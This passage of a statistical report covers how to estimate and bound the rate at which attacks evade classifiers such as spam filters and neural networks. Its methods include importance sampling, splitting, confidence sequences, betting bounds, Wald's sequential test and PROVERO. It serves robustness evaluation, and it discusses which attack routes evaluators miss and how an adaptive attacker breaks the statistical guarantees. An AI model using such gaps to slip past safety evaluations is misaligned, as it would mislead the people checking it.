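The estimator is still unbiased. In the nine-in-a-million case, the hidden-text attack has an average weight of 90,000 and raises the estimate by 100, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Over infinitely many evaluations, these overestimates exactly offset the low estimates, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one evaluation.

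Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that the same thing happens in a simple case. The input is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and failures occur above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$. A proposal centred on $\gamma$ finds only the upper failures, and the error calculated from the sample doesn't reveal that the lower ones are missing. For $\gamma=4$ and $k=0.75$, the true failure rate is 0.00138. The estimate would be around 0.00003, because a draw from the proposal lands among the lower failures with probability about $10^{-12}$.

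Another test problem was two-dimensional and had two separate routes to failure. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution as its proposal found only one route and underestimated the rate by about 50%. Yet its relative error, defined as the variance divided by the squared mean, appeared to be below 5% in most tests. Splitting also underestimated the rate, by 30% to 40%. A proposal that mixed two normal distributions performed well.

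An evaluator who knows the routes can fix this by including a component for each one in the proposal, as Bai and colleagues do. The spam filter would need at least one component each for misspellings, synonyms and hidden text. Bai and colleagues find the routes by analysing the network or random forest itself, so someone who can only submit inputs can't use their method.

A small plain sample is a useful check for unknown routes. In the hidden-text example, about 3,300 draws from the original sampler would include at least one hidden-text evasion 95% of the time. The mixture with $\alpha=0.1$ is less effective at small sample sizes because only about 100 of its 1,000 draws come from the original sampler, which gives it about a 9% chance of finding the route. If it finds one hidden-text evasion, the weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is ten times too high.

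Importance sampling saves effort only on the routes that the proposal covers. Showing with 95% confidence that unknown routes add less than $10^{-4}$ to the evasion rate still takes about 30,000 plain draws with no evasion by such a route.

### An upper bound that allows for missed routes

Arief and colleagues offer a partial remedy called Deep-PrAE, which estimates an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an attack evades, any attack at least as extreme in every respect also evades.

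Suppose an attack on a malware detector renames functions and adds lines of padding, and more of either never makes the file easier to detect. If the detector catches the file with six renamed functions and 40 lines of padding, it must also catch every version with at most six renamed functions and at most 40 lines of padding. Each failed attack therefore rules out evasion in a rectangle of attacks. The evaluator counts all attacks outside these rectangles as evasions, so if the sampler draws one of them with probability 0.002, the evasion rate is at most 0.002.

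In realistic problems, the edge of the cleared region is very jagged, which makes the probability of falling outside it hard to estimate. Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that still treats everything outside the cleared rectangles as a failure. Because this boundary is explicit, an optimisation program can search it for every region that the proposal needs to cover. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of landing beyond the boundary. In a simulation of one car following another, the proposal needed 42 components with the simpler boundary and 5,644 with the jagged one.

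On the two-dimensional problem, the bounds contained the true rate in every test, even though the first-stage samples came from the single-distribution method that had missed half of the failures. If the first-stage samples are poor, the bound becomes loose but remains valid, apart from sampling error in the second stage.

The upper bound assumes that if an attack fails, milder ones fail too. A spam filter might break this assumption by treating many misspellings as a sign of spam, so that it blocks a heavily altered message but lets a lightly altered one through. The bound could then be too low. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such cases. Their search also assumes normally distributed inputs, so it would have to be extended to handle attacks made of words.

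### Flat scores and slow chains

Splitting has a similar weakness, but it comes from the score and the moves. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that splitting with adaptive levels is unbiased if the scores vary continuously and the moves produce perfect samples at every level. Attacks on a real filter often meet neither condition.

If the filter returns only "blocked" or "delivered", every failed attack has the same score, so there are no levels between failure and evasion, and splitting reduces to plain sampling. Splitting can also stall when many particles tie for the highest score. If 60% tie, selecting the best tenth sets the level at that score and keeps all 60%. If no move then reaches a higher score, the procedure uses up queries without raising the level. The evaluator can use a second model's score instead, but the procedure may then discard real evasions that the second model ranks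 low.

Splitting can also underestimate the evasion rate if the score rises steadily toward only one kind of evasion. Suppose misspellings evade a filter at a rate of $10^{-6}$, and each added misspelling raises the score a little. Hidden text evades it at a rate of $10^{-5}$, but a partly hidden message scores the same as an ordinary one. The first 1,000 particles have only a 1% chance of including a hidden-text evasion. If they include none, the first levels remove the partly hidden messages, and the final estimate is about $10^{-6}$, one eleventh of the true rate.

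Slow chains reduce the variety of the particles. When 100 survivors are copied to make 1,000 particles and the moves barely change them, the evaluator has about 100 attacks' worth of information. After several levels, all the particles may descend from a handful of the original ones and follow the same route. If the levels are fixed in advance and the moves preserve the sampler's probabilities, the average estimate over many runs is still correct, but a typical run's estimate is too low and a few are much too high, as with a poor proposal.

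Longer chains help, and Webb and colleagues increased the number of moves until the estimate settled. They needed more moves for larger images and for rarer failures. Evaluators can also count how many of the original particles still have descendants at the end. Because all the particles in a run are related, the standard error should come from several independent runs, of which Webb and colleagues used 30. If the runs disagree, the chains move too slowly or there are too few particles. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since every run uses the same score and could miss the same route.

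## Stopping early without losing the confidence guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 draws to estimate any loss to within 0.01. A filter with a loss of 0.0104 needs far fewer, but the evaluator only learns this once the results come in. The intervals described so far lose their confidence guarantee if the evaluator tries to save draws by checking the interval after every batch and stopping when it is narrow enough.

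### What repeated checking does to an interval

Suppose a message has an evasion rate of exactly 0.01 and the evaluator hopes to report that the rate is below 0.01. If the first 299 draws contain no evasions, the 95% upper bound falls below 0.01 and the evaluator wrongly reports this. This happens with probability 0.0495. If one of the 299 draws was an evasion, the evaluator continues to 473 draws, where one evasion in total still gives a bound below 0.01. If there were two evasions by the 473rd draw, the evaluator continues to 628 draws, where a total of two still gives a bound below 0.01.

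Each bound is valid at 95% confidence if the evaluator chose that sample size in advance. The second attempt raises the probability of a false report by 2.6 percentage points and the third by another 1.8, bringing the total to 9.3%.

Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval greatly raises the error rate, as *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) notes, citing Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969). With normally distributed data and equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is 14% for five checks, 25% for twenty and 37% for a hundred. This chance approaches 100% as the checks continue, because the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean, implies that an evaluator who never stops checking will eventually see an interval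 miss.

### The bias from stopping at an evasion

Early stopping can also bias the estimate itself. A red team often works until something gets through and then writes up the result. If the first evasion comes on draw $T$, the obvious estimate of the evasion rate is $1/T$. Its average over many such evaluations is

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\right] = \frac{\theta\,\ln(1/\theta)}{1-\theta},$$

which is about 0.047 when the true rate is 0.01. One evaluation in a hundred ends on the first draw and reports a rate of 100%. Those evaluations alone contribute 0.01 to the average, as much as the entire true rate.

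The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found a correction. The evaluator continues until there have been $r$ evasions, with $r$ at least 2, and reports

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r-1}{T-1}.$$

Sampling always ends on an evasion, so the formula leaves out the last draw. This makes the estimate exactly unbiased. With $r=10$ and rare evasions, the uncorrected estimate $10/T$ is about 11% too high on average.

If a filter blocked every attack, this evaluator would never stop sampling, so the plan needs a maximum number of draws, $n$. If the evaluator reaches $n$ draws with only $k<r$ evasions, the estimate is $k/n$, and the procedure is still unbiased. Whether sampling ends at the $r$-th evasion or at the maximum, the estimate is the fraction of possible orderings with the same number of draws and evasions in which the first draw is an evasion. The first draw is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$, and averaging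 over orderings doesn't change that.

Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) showed that stopping after a fixed number of evasions is close to the best possible rule when the aim is a small relative error. This rule takes about as many evasions as sampling with a fixed sample size, but the evaluator doesn't need to know the loss in advance.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each sample size, that satisfies

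$$P(L \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta .$$

An ordinary 95% interval gives the weaker guarantee that $P(L\in C_n)\ge 1-\delta$ for each $n$ separately. The stronger guarantee puts "for every $n$" inside the probability, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes. If all the intervals contain the true loss, so does the one at which the evaluator stops, whether the reason for stopping is a narrow interval, an empty budget or a deadline.

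The simplest construction treats the 5% error probability as an allowance and divides it among the sample sizes. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \cdots = \pi^2/6$, the shares

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

add up to exactly $\delta$. Putting $\delta_n$ into Hoeffding's inequality gives the half-width

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}} .$$

The chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most $\delta$. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this schedule for experiments that alter a neural network's internal activity.

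At 18,445 draws, the half-width is 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the fixed-size bound. Reducing it to 0.010 takes about 139,400 draws, so the evaluator would do better to fix the sample size.

### Spending the allowance more carefully

The schedule widens the interval because it assigns part of $\delta$ to a check after every draw, though the data hardly change from one draw to the next. An evaluator who instead checks at 1,000 draws, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on can give the $k$-th check the share $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. The check at 16,000 draws is then only the fifth, and the half-width is 0.015 instead of 0.027. But an evaluator who just misses the target at one check has to double the sample before the next.

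Howard and colleagues get around this by stitching. They divide the sample sizes into stretches, each twice as long as the last, and give each stretch a share of the allowance. Within a stretch, a single straight line can limit the accumulated error at every sample size at once, so they pick the line that is tightest near the middle. A smooth curve above all the lines then gives a bound for every $n$. Their formula is for data that vary like a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1. Losses between 0 and 1 behave at worst like one with a standard deviation of ½, which halves the width:

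$$\hat L \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The half-width is 0.0156 at 18,445 draws and reaches 0.010 at about 45,400. The sample size now enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which barely grows.

Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched bound only to people who need a simple formula. They also give a normal mixture bound, which averages over many lines instead of stitching a few together and can be tuned to be tightest at a chosen sample size. When it is tuned for 18,445 draws, its half-width there is 0.0112, which is 12% wider than the fixed-size bound, but it holds at every sample size. It is looser than the stitched bound at small samples, with a half-width of 0.073 at 1,000 draws compared with 0.065 for the stitched bound.

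### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have, which occurs when half the attacks evade. At a loss of 0.0104, the true variance is about 4% of that. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance in the sample. In the version of Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, the half-width for losses between 0 and 1 is

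$$c = \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed losses. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, later improved the constants.

The second term guards against an estimated variance that is small by chance. If 1,000 draws contain no evasions, $\hat\sigma$ is zero but the half-width is still 0.012. When evasions are very rare, this term makes the bound several times wider than the exact binomial one.

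### Betting against a candidate value

The tightest sequences come from an idea that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe as a game. For each candidate value $m$ of the loss, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets on the next attack at odds that would be fair if $m$ were the true loss. After $n$ attacks, the money in game $m$ is

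$$K_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(V_i-m)\bigr).$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ is positive for a bet on an evasion and negative for a bet on a failure. The evaluator can base it on the results so far, but must choose it before seeing $V_i$ and can't stake more than the money available.

If $m$ is the true loss, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the evaluator can therefore reject a candidate $m$ once the money in its game reaches 20. The candidates whose games have not reached 20 form a 95% confidence sequence.

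For the candidate $m=0.01$, an evaluator who stakes all the money on each attack failing multiplies it by $1/0.99$ with each failure and passes 20 after 299 failures. This is the familiar number, but the evaluator can now check the result after every draw. However, a single evasion wipes out the money. An evaluator who stakes half the money each time needs 595 failures to reach 20, but each evasion then only halves the money, which adds about 138 draws.

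The evaluator can do better by using the data to set the stake. After $n$ draws with $k$ evasions, the evaluator can estimate the probability that the next attack evades as $\hat p=(k+1)/(n+2)$ and bet accordingly. This multiplies the money by $\hat p/m$ after an evasion and by $(1-\hat p)/(1-m)$ after a failure. With 10 evasions in 1,000 draws, the resulting interval runs from 0.0021 to 0.0279. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data is about half as wide, but its guarantee holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

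The next table compares the methods at 18,445 draws with 192 evasions, about what the message filter would produce.

| Method | Valid at any stopping point | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | no | 0.0015 |
| Hoeffding | no | 0.0100 |
| Hoeffding, allowance divided among all draws | yes | 0.0254 |
| Stitched | yes | 0.0156 |
| Normal mixture, set for this sample size | yes | 0.0112 |
| Empirical Bernstein, allowance divided among all draws | yes | 0.0091 |
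| Betting, with the learned stake | yes | 0.0032 |

If evasions occur at the expected rate, the betting sequence reaches a half-width of 0.01 after about 1,750 draws, less than a tenth of the fixed sample size that Hoeffding's inequality needs. In Asiaee's experiments, betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials to certify a claim than Hoeffding-style sequences did. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) lists the older Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting, so the improvement comes from choosing better stakes.

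The losses don't have to be 0 or 1, so an evaluator who runs several attacks on each message can record the fraction of those attacks that evade the classifier as one observation.

### Stopping at a target width

A stopping rule is easy to write once we have a confidence sequence. The rule below uses the empirical Bernstein bound each time the sample size doubles. Mnih and colleagues designed their published rule for a target relative error, but the same confidence limits work for a target interval width.

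1. Choose the error probability $\delta$, the target half-width $t$ and a maximum number of draws.
2. Draw attacks until the next check, which comes at 1,000 draws, then 2,000, 4,000 and so on.
3. At the $k$-th check, compute the average loss $\hat L$ and the half-width $c$, with $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ in place of $\delta$.
4. Set the lower limit to the largest value of $\hat L-c$ at any check so far, or to 0 if that is negative. Set the upper limit to the smallest value of $\hat L+c$ so far.
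5. Stop if the limits are at most $2t$ apart, and report them. At the maximum number of draws, report the limits whatever their distance.

Step 4 is valid because the confidence guarantee covers all the intervals at once, and if they all contain the true loss, their overlap contains it too. For the message filter with $t=0.01$, the rule stops at 8,000 draws about three-quarters of the time and at 4,000 in nearly all other cases. Its limits are wider than those of the betting sequence, but an evaluator can check them with a pocket calculator.

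Mnih and colleagues use a default growth factor of 1.1 instead of 2, which reduces the overshoot. They also give a slightly wider bound that holds for every draw between two checks, so the evaluator can stop after any draw.

The confidence limits are still valid at the stopping point, but the average $\hat L$ may be slightly biased. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, warns that an estimate that is unbiased at a fixed sample size may be biased when the stopping point depends on the data.

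### Stopping at a target relative error

A half-width of 0.01 says little about a filter that lets through one attack in 10,000. There the evaluator wants an estimate within, say, 10% of the true loss, whatever that loss is. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, studied this problem for any quantity between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known. For attacks that either succeed or fail, their simplest rule is as follows:

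1. Choose the relative error $\varepsilon$ and the error probability $\delta$, and compute
$$\Upsilon = 1+(1+\varepsilon)\,\frac{4(e-2)\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$
2. Draw attacks until the number of evasions reaches $\Upsilon$, and call the number of draws $T$.
3. Report $\Upsilon/T$.

For a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, $\Upsilon$ is 1,166.8, so the rule stops at the 1,167th evasion. This takes about 112,000 draws for the message filter and 11.7 million for a classifier with a loss of $10^{-4}$. If the judge costs one cent per draw, the 11.7 million draws would cost 117,000 dollars.

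The rule is more cautious than necessary when each attack simply succeeds or fails. After 1,167 evasions, the relative standard error is about 3%, so a 10% error is more than three standard errors and occurs far less than 5% of the time. When evasions are rare, a direct calculation shows that stopping at about 390 evasions and using Haldane's correction is enough to keep the relative error within 10% at 95% confidence.

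Dagum and colleagues' second algorithm, AA, helps when a judge gives graded scores that vary little. It makes a rough estimate of the average, uses this to estimate the variance, and then calculates how many more draws it needs. According to Mnih and colleagues, Dagum and colleagues proved that no rule with the same guarantee can beat AA by more than a constant factor. In simulations, however, Mnih and colleagues' rule, which uses no draws for preliminary estimates, usually stopped sooner. The target was a relative error of 10% at 90% confidence, and none of the rules compared ever missed by more than 10%, which suggests that all of them are conservative.

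None of these rules ever stops if the loss is zero. If the evaluator has also been computing a confidence sequence, they can report its upper limit when they reach the maximum number of draws.

### Why the weights need a known maximum

The bounds above assume that each observation lies in a known range. In importance sampling, each evasion is multiplied by a weight, which may have no useful upper limit. In the hidden-text example from the previous section, a sample that misses the hidden-text evasions looks the same as one from a filter where they don't exist, so the evaluator can't calculate from the sample how much they add to the expected loss. *Near Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* cites proofs from 1956 and 1963 that a useful guarantee is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

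Without a maximum weight, the betting argument fails for upper limits on the loss. To support an upper limit, the evaluator bets that the next observation will be small. Any such bet could lose more money than the evaluator has, and Ville's inequality applies only if the evaluator's balance can never go negative. Bets that the next observation will be large are still safe, because an observation can't fall below zero, so a weighted sample can always support a lower limit on the loss.

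If the largest possible weight is $W$, the evaluator can divide every observation by $W$, apply any of the methods above and multiply the resulting limits by $W$. Asiaee bounds the weights by mixing in the original sampler, as in the previous section. The evaluator may change the rest of the mixture during the evaluation to concentrate on attacks that have been working, as long as the evaluator fixes the mixture before each draw.

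Relying on the cap requires many more draws, though. With a loss of $10^{-4}$ and the earlier proposal, 10% of draws evade, each with a weight of 0.001. If the evaluator knew that no evasion had a larger weight, the 1,167 evasions would take only about 11,700 draws. If the evaluator knows only that the mixture caps the weights at 10, the same rule takes about 117 million draws, ten times as many as plain sampling. A rule that adapts to the variance, such as AA, reduces this to roughly the number plain sampling needs.

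### Sequential evaluation of language models

Several papers from 2026 apply confidence sequences to language models, where every test item costs money to run or judge. *CELEUS* gives the most detailed savings. It starts from a fixed pool of $N$ test items and gives each one a surrogate score, which is a cheap guess at the loss from a smaller model. After evaluating each new item $i$, it computes

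$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{evaluated before}}\ell_j+\sum_{\text{not yet evaluated}}\tilde\ell_j\Bigr)+\frac{\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i}{N\,q(i)},$$

where $\ell$ is a true loss, $\tilde\ell$ a surrogate score and $q(i)$ the probability of choosing item $i$ in that round. The first part fills the gaps with guesses, and the second corrects for the guesses being wrong. The average of $\hat S$ is the true loss over the pool even if the surrogate is useless, so a bad surrogate makes the interval wider but not invalid. The method prefers items where it expects the surrogate to be wrong, and gives every remaining item some minimum probability. A betting sequence then turns the values of $\hat S$ into an interval.

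The experiments stopped when the 95% interval was 0.05 wide. The table shows the median number of items evaluated on benchmarks of film-review sentiment (SST-2), exam questions (MMLU) and news topics (AG News).

| Benchmark | Pool | Standard betting sequence | *CELEUS* without surrogate or guided choice | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
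| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saved 54% to 62% of the evaluations. The middle version, which picks items uniformly and uses no surrogate, achieved more than half of that saving. Adding surrogate scores and guided choice cut the remaining evaluations by 18% to 37%.

In a separate synthetic test, 95% intervals from an earlier method called Cer-Eval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with at most 3% for the methods based on betting. Cer-Eval groups similar items and adjusts the groups as results come in, but its proof assumes that the groups stay the same.

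A set of attacks is usually much smaller than these pools. *CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for the difference between the pool and the population it came from, and evaluating more of the pool doesn't reduce this extra width. With the settings in the experiments, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 items couldn't give an interval as narrow as 0.05 for the population, even if the evaluator tested every item.

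Choosing items strategically doesn't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026), the evaluator uses older models' records to predict which of 500 questions a new model will get right, and picks questions based on those predictions. On synthetic data, no selection method was best in every setting, and picking uniformly at random was often competitive. A question that is unlikely to be picked gets a large weight when it is picked, so the evaluator has to keep every bet small to avoid going broke. In one comparison where the evaluator knew the true probabilities, betting did much worse with the supposedly better selection method than with uniform selection.

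Stratified designs have a similar drawback that is easy to miss. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a single confidence sequence for the whole mix of test items with adding up separate sequences for each group. For $J$ equally common groups, using separate sequences makes the final interval at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide. With three attack families and Hoeffding-style widths, the interval would be about twice as wide, and the evaluator would need about four times as many draws to match the width from a single sequence.

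Separate sequences are still useful if the evaluator has to report on each family or expects the mix of attacks to change. For one fixed mix, Hait recommends sampling the families in their natural proportions and using a single sequence. An evaluator can oversample a dangerous family by using weights, whose maximum is known here because there are only a few families.

### What these methods assume about the attacker

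None of the 2026 experiments involved attackers who react to a classifier. *CELEUS* used the three benchmarks above and a set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text from a model, and each item had a fixed loss. Asiaee tested small image networks and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Hsu and Shekhar used synthetic question sets, and Hait used simulations and a replay of existing benchmark results. The measured savings may not carry over to attacks, especially because a target width of 0.05 is too coarse for most filters.

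The guarantee still holds if the sampler stays the same throughout the evaluation. The evaluator can change how to bet and when to stop, but the betting game described above requires each new attack to have the same average loss given everything that came before. An attacker who learns during the evaluation violates this requirement.

In that case, the bounds of Howard and colleagues still cover the average, over the attempts so far, of each attempt's chance of success at the time it was made. Suppose an attacker has no chance in the first 5,000 attempts, then discovers a trick and succeeds 2% of the time in the next 5,000. The confidence sequence covers the average of 0.01, which is correct for the 10,000 attempts but is half the rate that the operator will face the next day. For attackers who learn, the independent draw is again the whole campaign.

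## Deciding whether the loss is below a fixed limit

An operator deciding whether to release a filter may only need to know whether its loss is low enough. Suppose a loss of 0.01 is acceptable and a loss of 0.02 is not. If 5 of the first 20 sampled attacks evade the filter, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.09 to 0.49. The interval is wide, but all of it is above 0.02, so the operator can already reject the filter. An accurate estimate can take many samples whatever the loss is, but a decision takes many only when the loss is close to the limit.

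### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It compares two candidate rates, $p_0$ and a higher rate $p_1$. After each draw, the evaluator works out how much more probable the results so far would be at $p_1$ than at $p_0$. With $k$ evasions in $n$ draws, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$S_n = k\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

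The evaluator stops and reports a high loss when $S_n$ reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, or a low loss when $S_n$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Otherwise, the evaluator draws again. The accepted probability of reporting a high loss when the rate is $p_0$ is $\alpha$, and the accepted probability of reporting a low loss when the rate is $p_1$ is $\beta$. According to *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026), this is the traditional test in statistical model checking, which checks software by sampling its runs.

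For rates of 0.01 and 0.02 with 5% error probabilities, the boundaries are at $\pm 2.944$. Each evasion adds 0.693 to $S_n$ and each failed attack subtracts 0.01015. With no evasions, the test stops after 291 draws and the evaluator reports a low loss. Each evasion delays that result by about 69 draws. The evaluator reports a high loss if five evasions occur within the first 56 draws.

The average numbers of draws in the table are calculated with Wald's approximate formulas. The exact averages are up to about 10% higher, because the last evasion usually takes $S_n$ slightly past the boundary.

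| True loss | Average draws | Chance of reporting a low loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 310 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 850 | 95% |
| 0.0144 | 1,230 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 680 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 50 | almost 0% |

A test with a fixed sample size and the same error probabilities needs about 1,550 draws, whatever the loss is. *DP-SPRT* (2025), which adapts Wald's test to private data, cites Wald's proof that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller average sample size at either of the two rates.

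The ratio also equals the evaluator's money in the betting game from the previous section, if the evaluator bets against a loss of 0.01 as though the true loss were 0.02. Wald's boundaries are ratios of 19 and 1/19, which guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to at most 10%. With boundaries of 20 and 1/20, Ville's inequality limits each error probability to 5%, and a run without evasions takes 296 draws instead of 291.

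Developers of AI agents have started to use the test because each trial costs money. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should pass 90% of its trials and a developer who wants to detect a drop to 80%. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials, whether or not the drop has happened.

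Some published estimates of how many sessions Wald's test saves are too optimistic. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that telling a success rate of 0.85 from 0.95 takes about 58 sessions with Wald's test and about 184 with Hoeffding's inequality, which is about right. For an accuracy of 0.01, it reports about 300 sessions against 18,445. But by the paper's own formula, telling 0.85 from 0.86 with Wald's test takes about 7,500 sessions. The formula gives 300 when an agent that never fails is tested against a failure rate of 1%.

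### Between the two rates

The error limits apply only when the loss is at most 0.01 or at least 0.02. Between those values, the evaluator could make either report, and neither would count as an error. At a loss of 0.015, for example, the evaluator would report a low loss a little over 40% of the time. A report of a low loss therefore supports the claim that the loss is below 0.02, but not the claim that it is below 0.01.

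An operator whose limit is 0.01 has to choose stricter rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which is about driver-assistance systems, likewise requires both rates to be stricter than the acceptable threshold, so that a substandard system passes with probability at most $\alpha$. With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, a report of a low loss supports the claim that the loss is below 0.01, and a run without evasions takes 585 draws.

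That is nearly twice the 299 draws of the earlier zero-evasion plan, which supports the same claim, but the extra draws make a good filter less likely to fail. A filter with a loss of 0.005 has a 78% chance of letting through at least one attack in 299 and so failing the zero-evasion plan, but only about a 5% chance of failing Wald's test.

Wald's test also has no maximum sample size. At the hardest loss in the table, more than a quarter of runs need more than the 1,550 draws used by the fixed-size test, and about 7% need more than 3,000. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) points out that the average can exceed the fixed size too. If we lower both error rates from 5% to 0.1%, Wald's test averages about 6,800 draws at the hardest loss, compared with 5,500 for a fixed-size test.

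In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average sample size at the true rate where that average is largest. Weiss noted, in a remark quoted in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021), that finding the answer takes a lot of computation even when each draw can only succeed or fail. The gain over Wald's test is moderate. For rates of 0.3 and 0.5 with 5% error probabilities, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports a worst-case average of 45.2 draws for a test of this kind and 50.8 for Wald's test with carefully adjusted boundaries.

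An evaluator with a limited budget can set a maximum number of sampled attacks and report "undecided" on reaching it. This doesn't raise the chance of wrongly reporting that the loss is above or below the limit, whereas reporting the conclusion for whichever boundary is closer would.

### How PROVERO narrows the question

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that makes such decisions for neural networks. The user chooses a limit $\tau$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. The tool returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the true rate $p$ is at most $\tau$, and "no" with at least that probability if $p$ is above $\tau+\eta$. As in Wald's test, there is no guarantee if $p$ is between $\tau$ and $\tau+\eta$.

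The basic component is a fixed-size test of two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. It makes

$$N = \frac{\bigl(\sqrt{3\tau_1}+\sqrt{2\tau_2}\bigr)^2}{(\tau_2-\tau_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta'}$$

draws and compares the share of evasions with a cut-off between the thresholds. If $p$ is at most $\tau_1$, the share is above the cut-off with probability at most $\delta'$. If $p$ is above $\tau_2$, the share is at or below it with probability at most $\delta'$. Thresholds that are far apart need few draws, so PROVERO starts with those:

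1. Set $\delta'=\delta/n$, where $n$ is the largest number of tests the procedure might run, about $3+\log_2\frac{\tau}{\eta}+\log_2\frac{1-\tau-\eta}{\eta}$ when both logarithms are positive.
2. Test the thresholds 0 and $\tau$. If the share is low, return "yes".
3. Test the thresholds $\tau+\eta$ and 1. If the share is high, return "no".
4. Halve both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the limit, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws.
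5. Once neither interval is wider than $\eta$, test $\tau$ and $\tau+\eta$ and return the result.

A low share in step 2 justifies a "yes" because it would be unlikely if $p$ were above $\tau$. Similarly, a high share in step 3 would be unlikely if $p$ were at or below $\tau+\eta$. PROVERO can return a wrong answer only if one of its tests is wrong. Each test is wrong with probability at most $\delta/n$, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most $\delta$.

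Baluta and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 and an error probability of 0.01. By their formula, estimating the rate directly takes over 55 million draws. They report that PROVERO needs 4,246 draws if the true rate is 0.3.

In such a run, PROVERO's first two tests take 152 and 37 draws and usually settle nothing. The third test, of the thresholds 0.05 and 0.1, takes 2,110 draws and at this rate can produce a "yes" only by a fluke. The fourth, of 0.101 and 0.5505, takes only 96 draws and usually returns "no". If it doesn't, the next test takes more than 10,000 draws.

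The 55 million draws are a weak baseline, though. Hoeffding's inequality gives 10.6 million for the same accuracy, and a fixed-size test of 0.1 against 0.101 with 1% error rates needs about 2 million. When the true rate is 0.3, PROVERO still needs far fewer than 2 million draws, but Wald's test would need only about 2,100 on average, because it keeps all its draws while PROVERO starts each test afresh.

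### Adversarial density in 38 networks

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on small changes to images. They define adversarial density as the fraction of inputs within a given distance of an image that the network labels differently from the image itself. In this report's terms, it is the image's evasion rate when the sampler is equally likely to pick any permitted change.

The tests of PROVERO covered 33 networks that read handwritten digits and five larger ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. All are old by today's standards. PROVERO returned "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of cases on the digit networks and more than 98% on the larger ones. ERAN, a verification tool that tries to prove that no change within the permitted distance produces an evasion, ran out of time on the larger networks. On the digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images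 once the permitted change exceeded 0.05. PROVERO's answers support a weaker claim than ERAN's proofs, since a low density of evasions doesn't rule out one that an attacker could find by searching.

Baluta and colleagues also measured each image's "adversarial hardness", the largest distance at which PROVERO still returned "yes" for a density limit of 0.001. They compared it with the smallest change that two well-known gradient-based attacks, PGD and C&W, needed to fool the network. The correlation averaged 0.858 across networks for PGD (ranging from 0.58 to 0.98) and 0.844 for C&W (ranging from 0.39 to 0.99).

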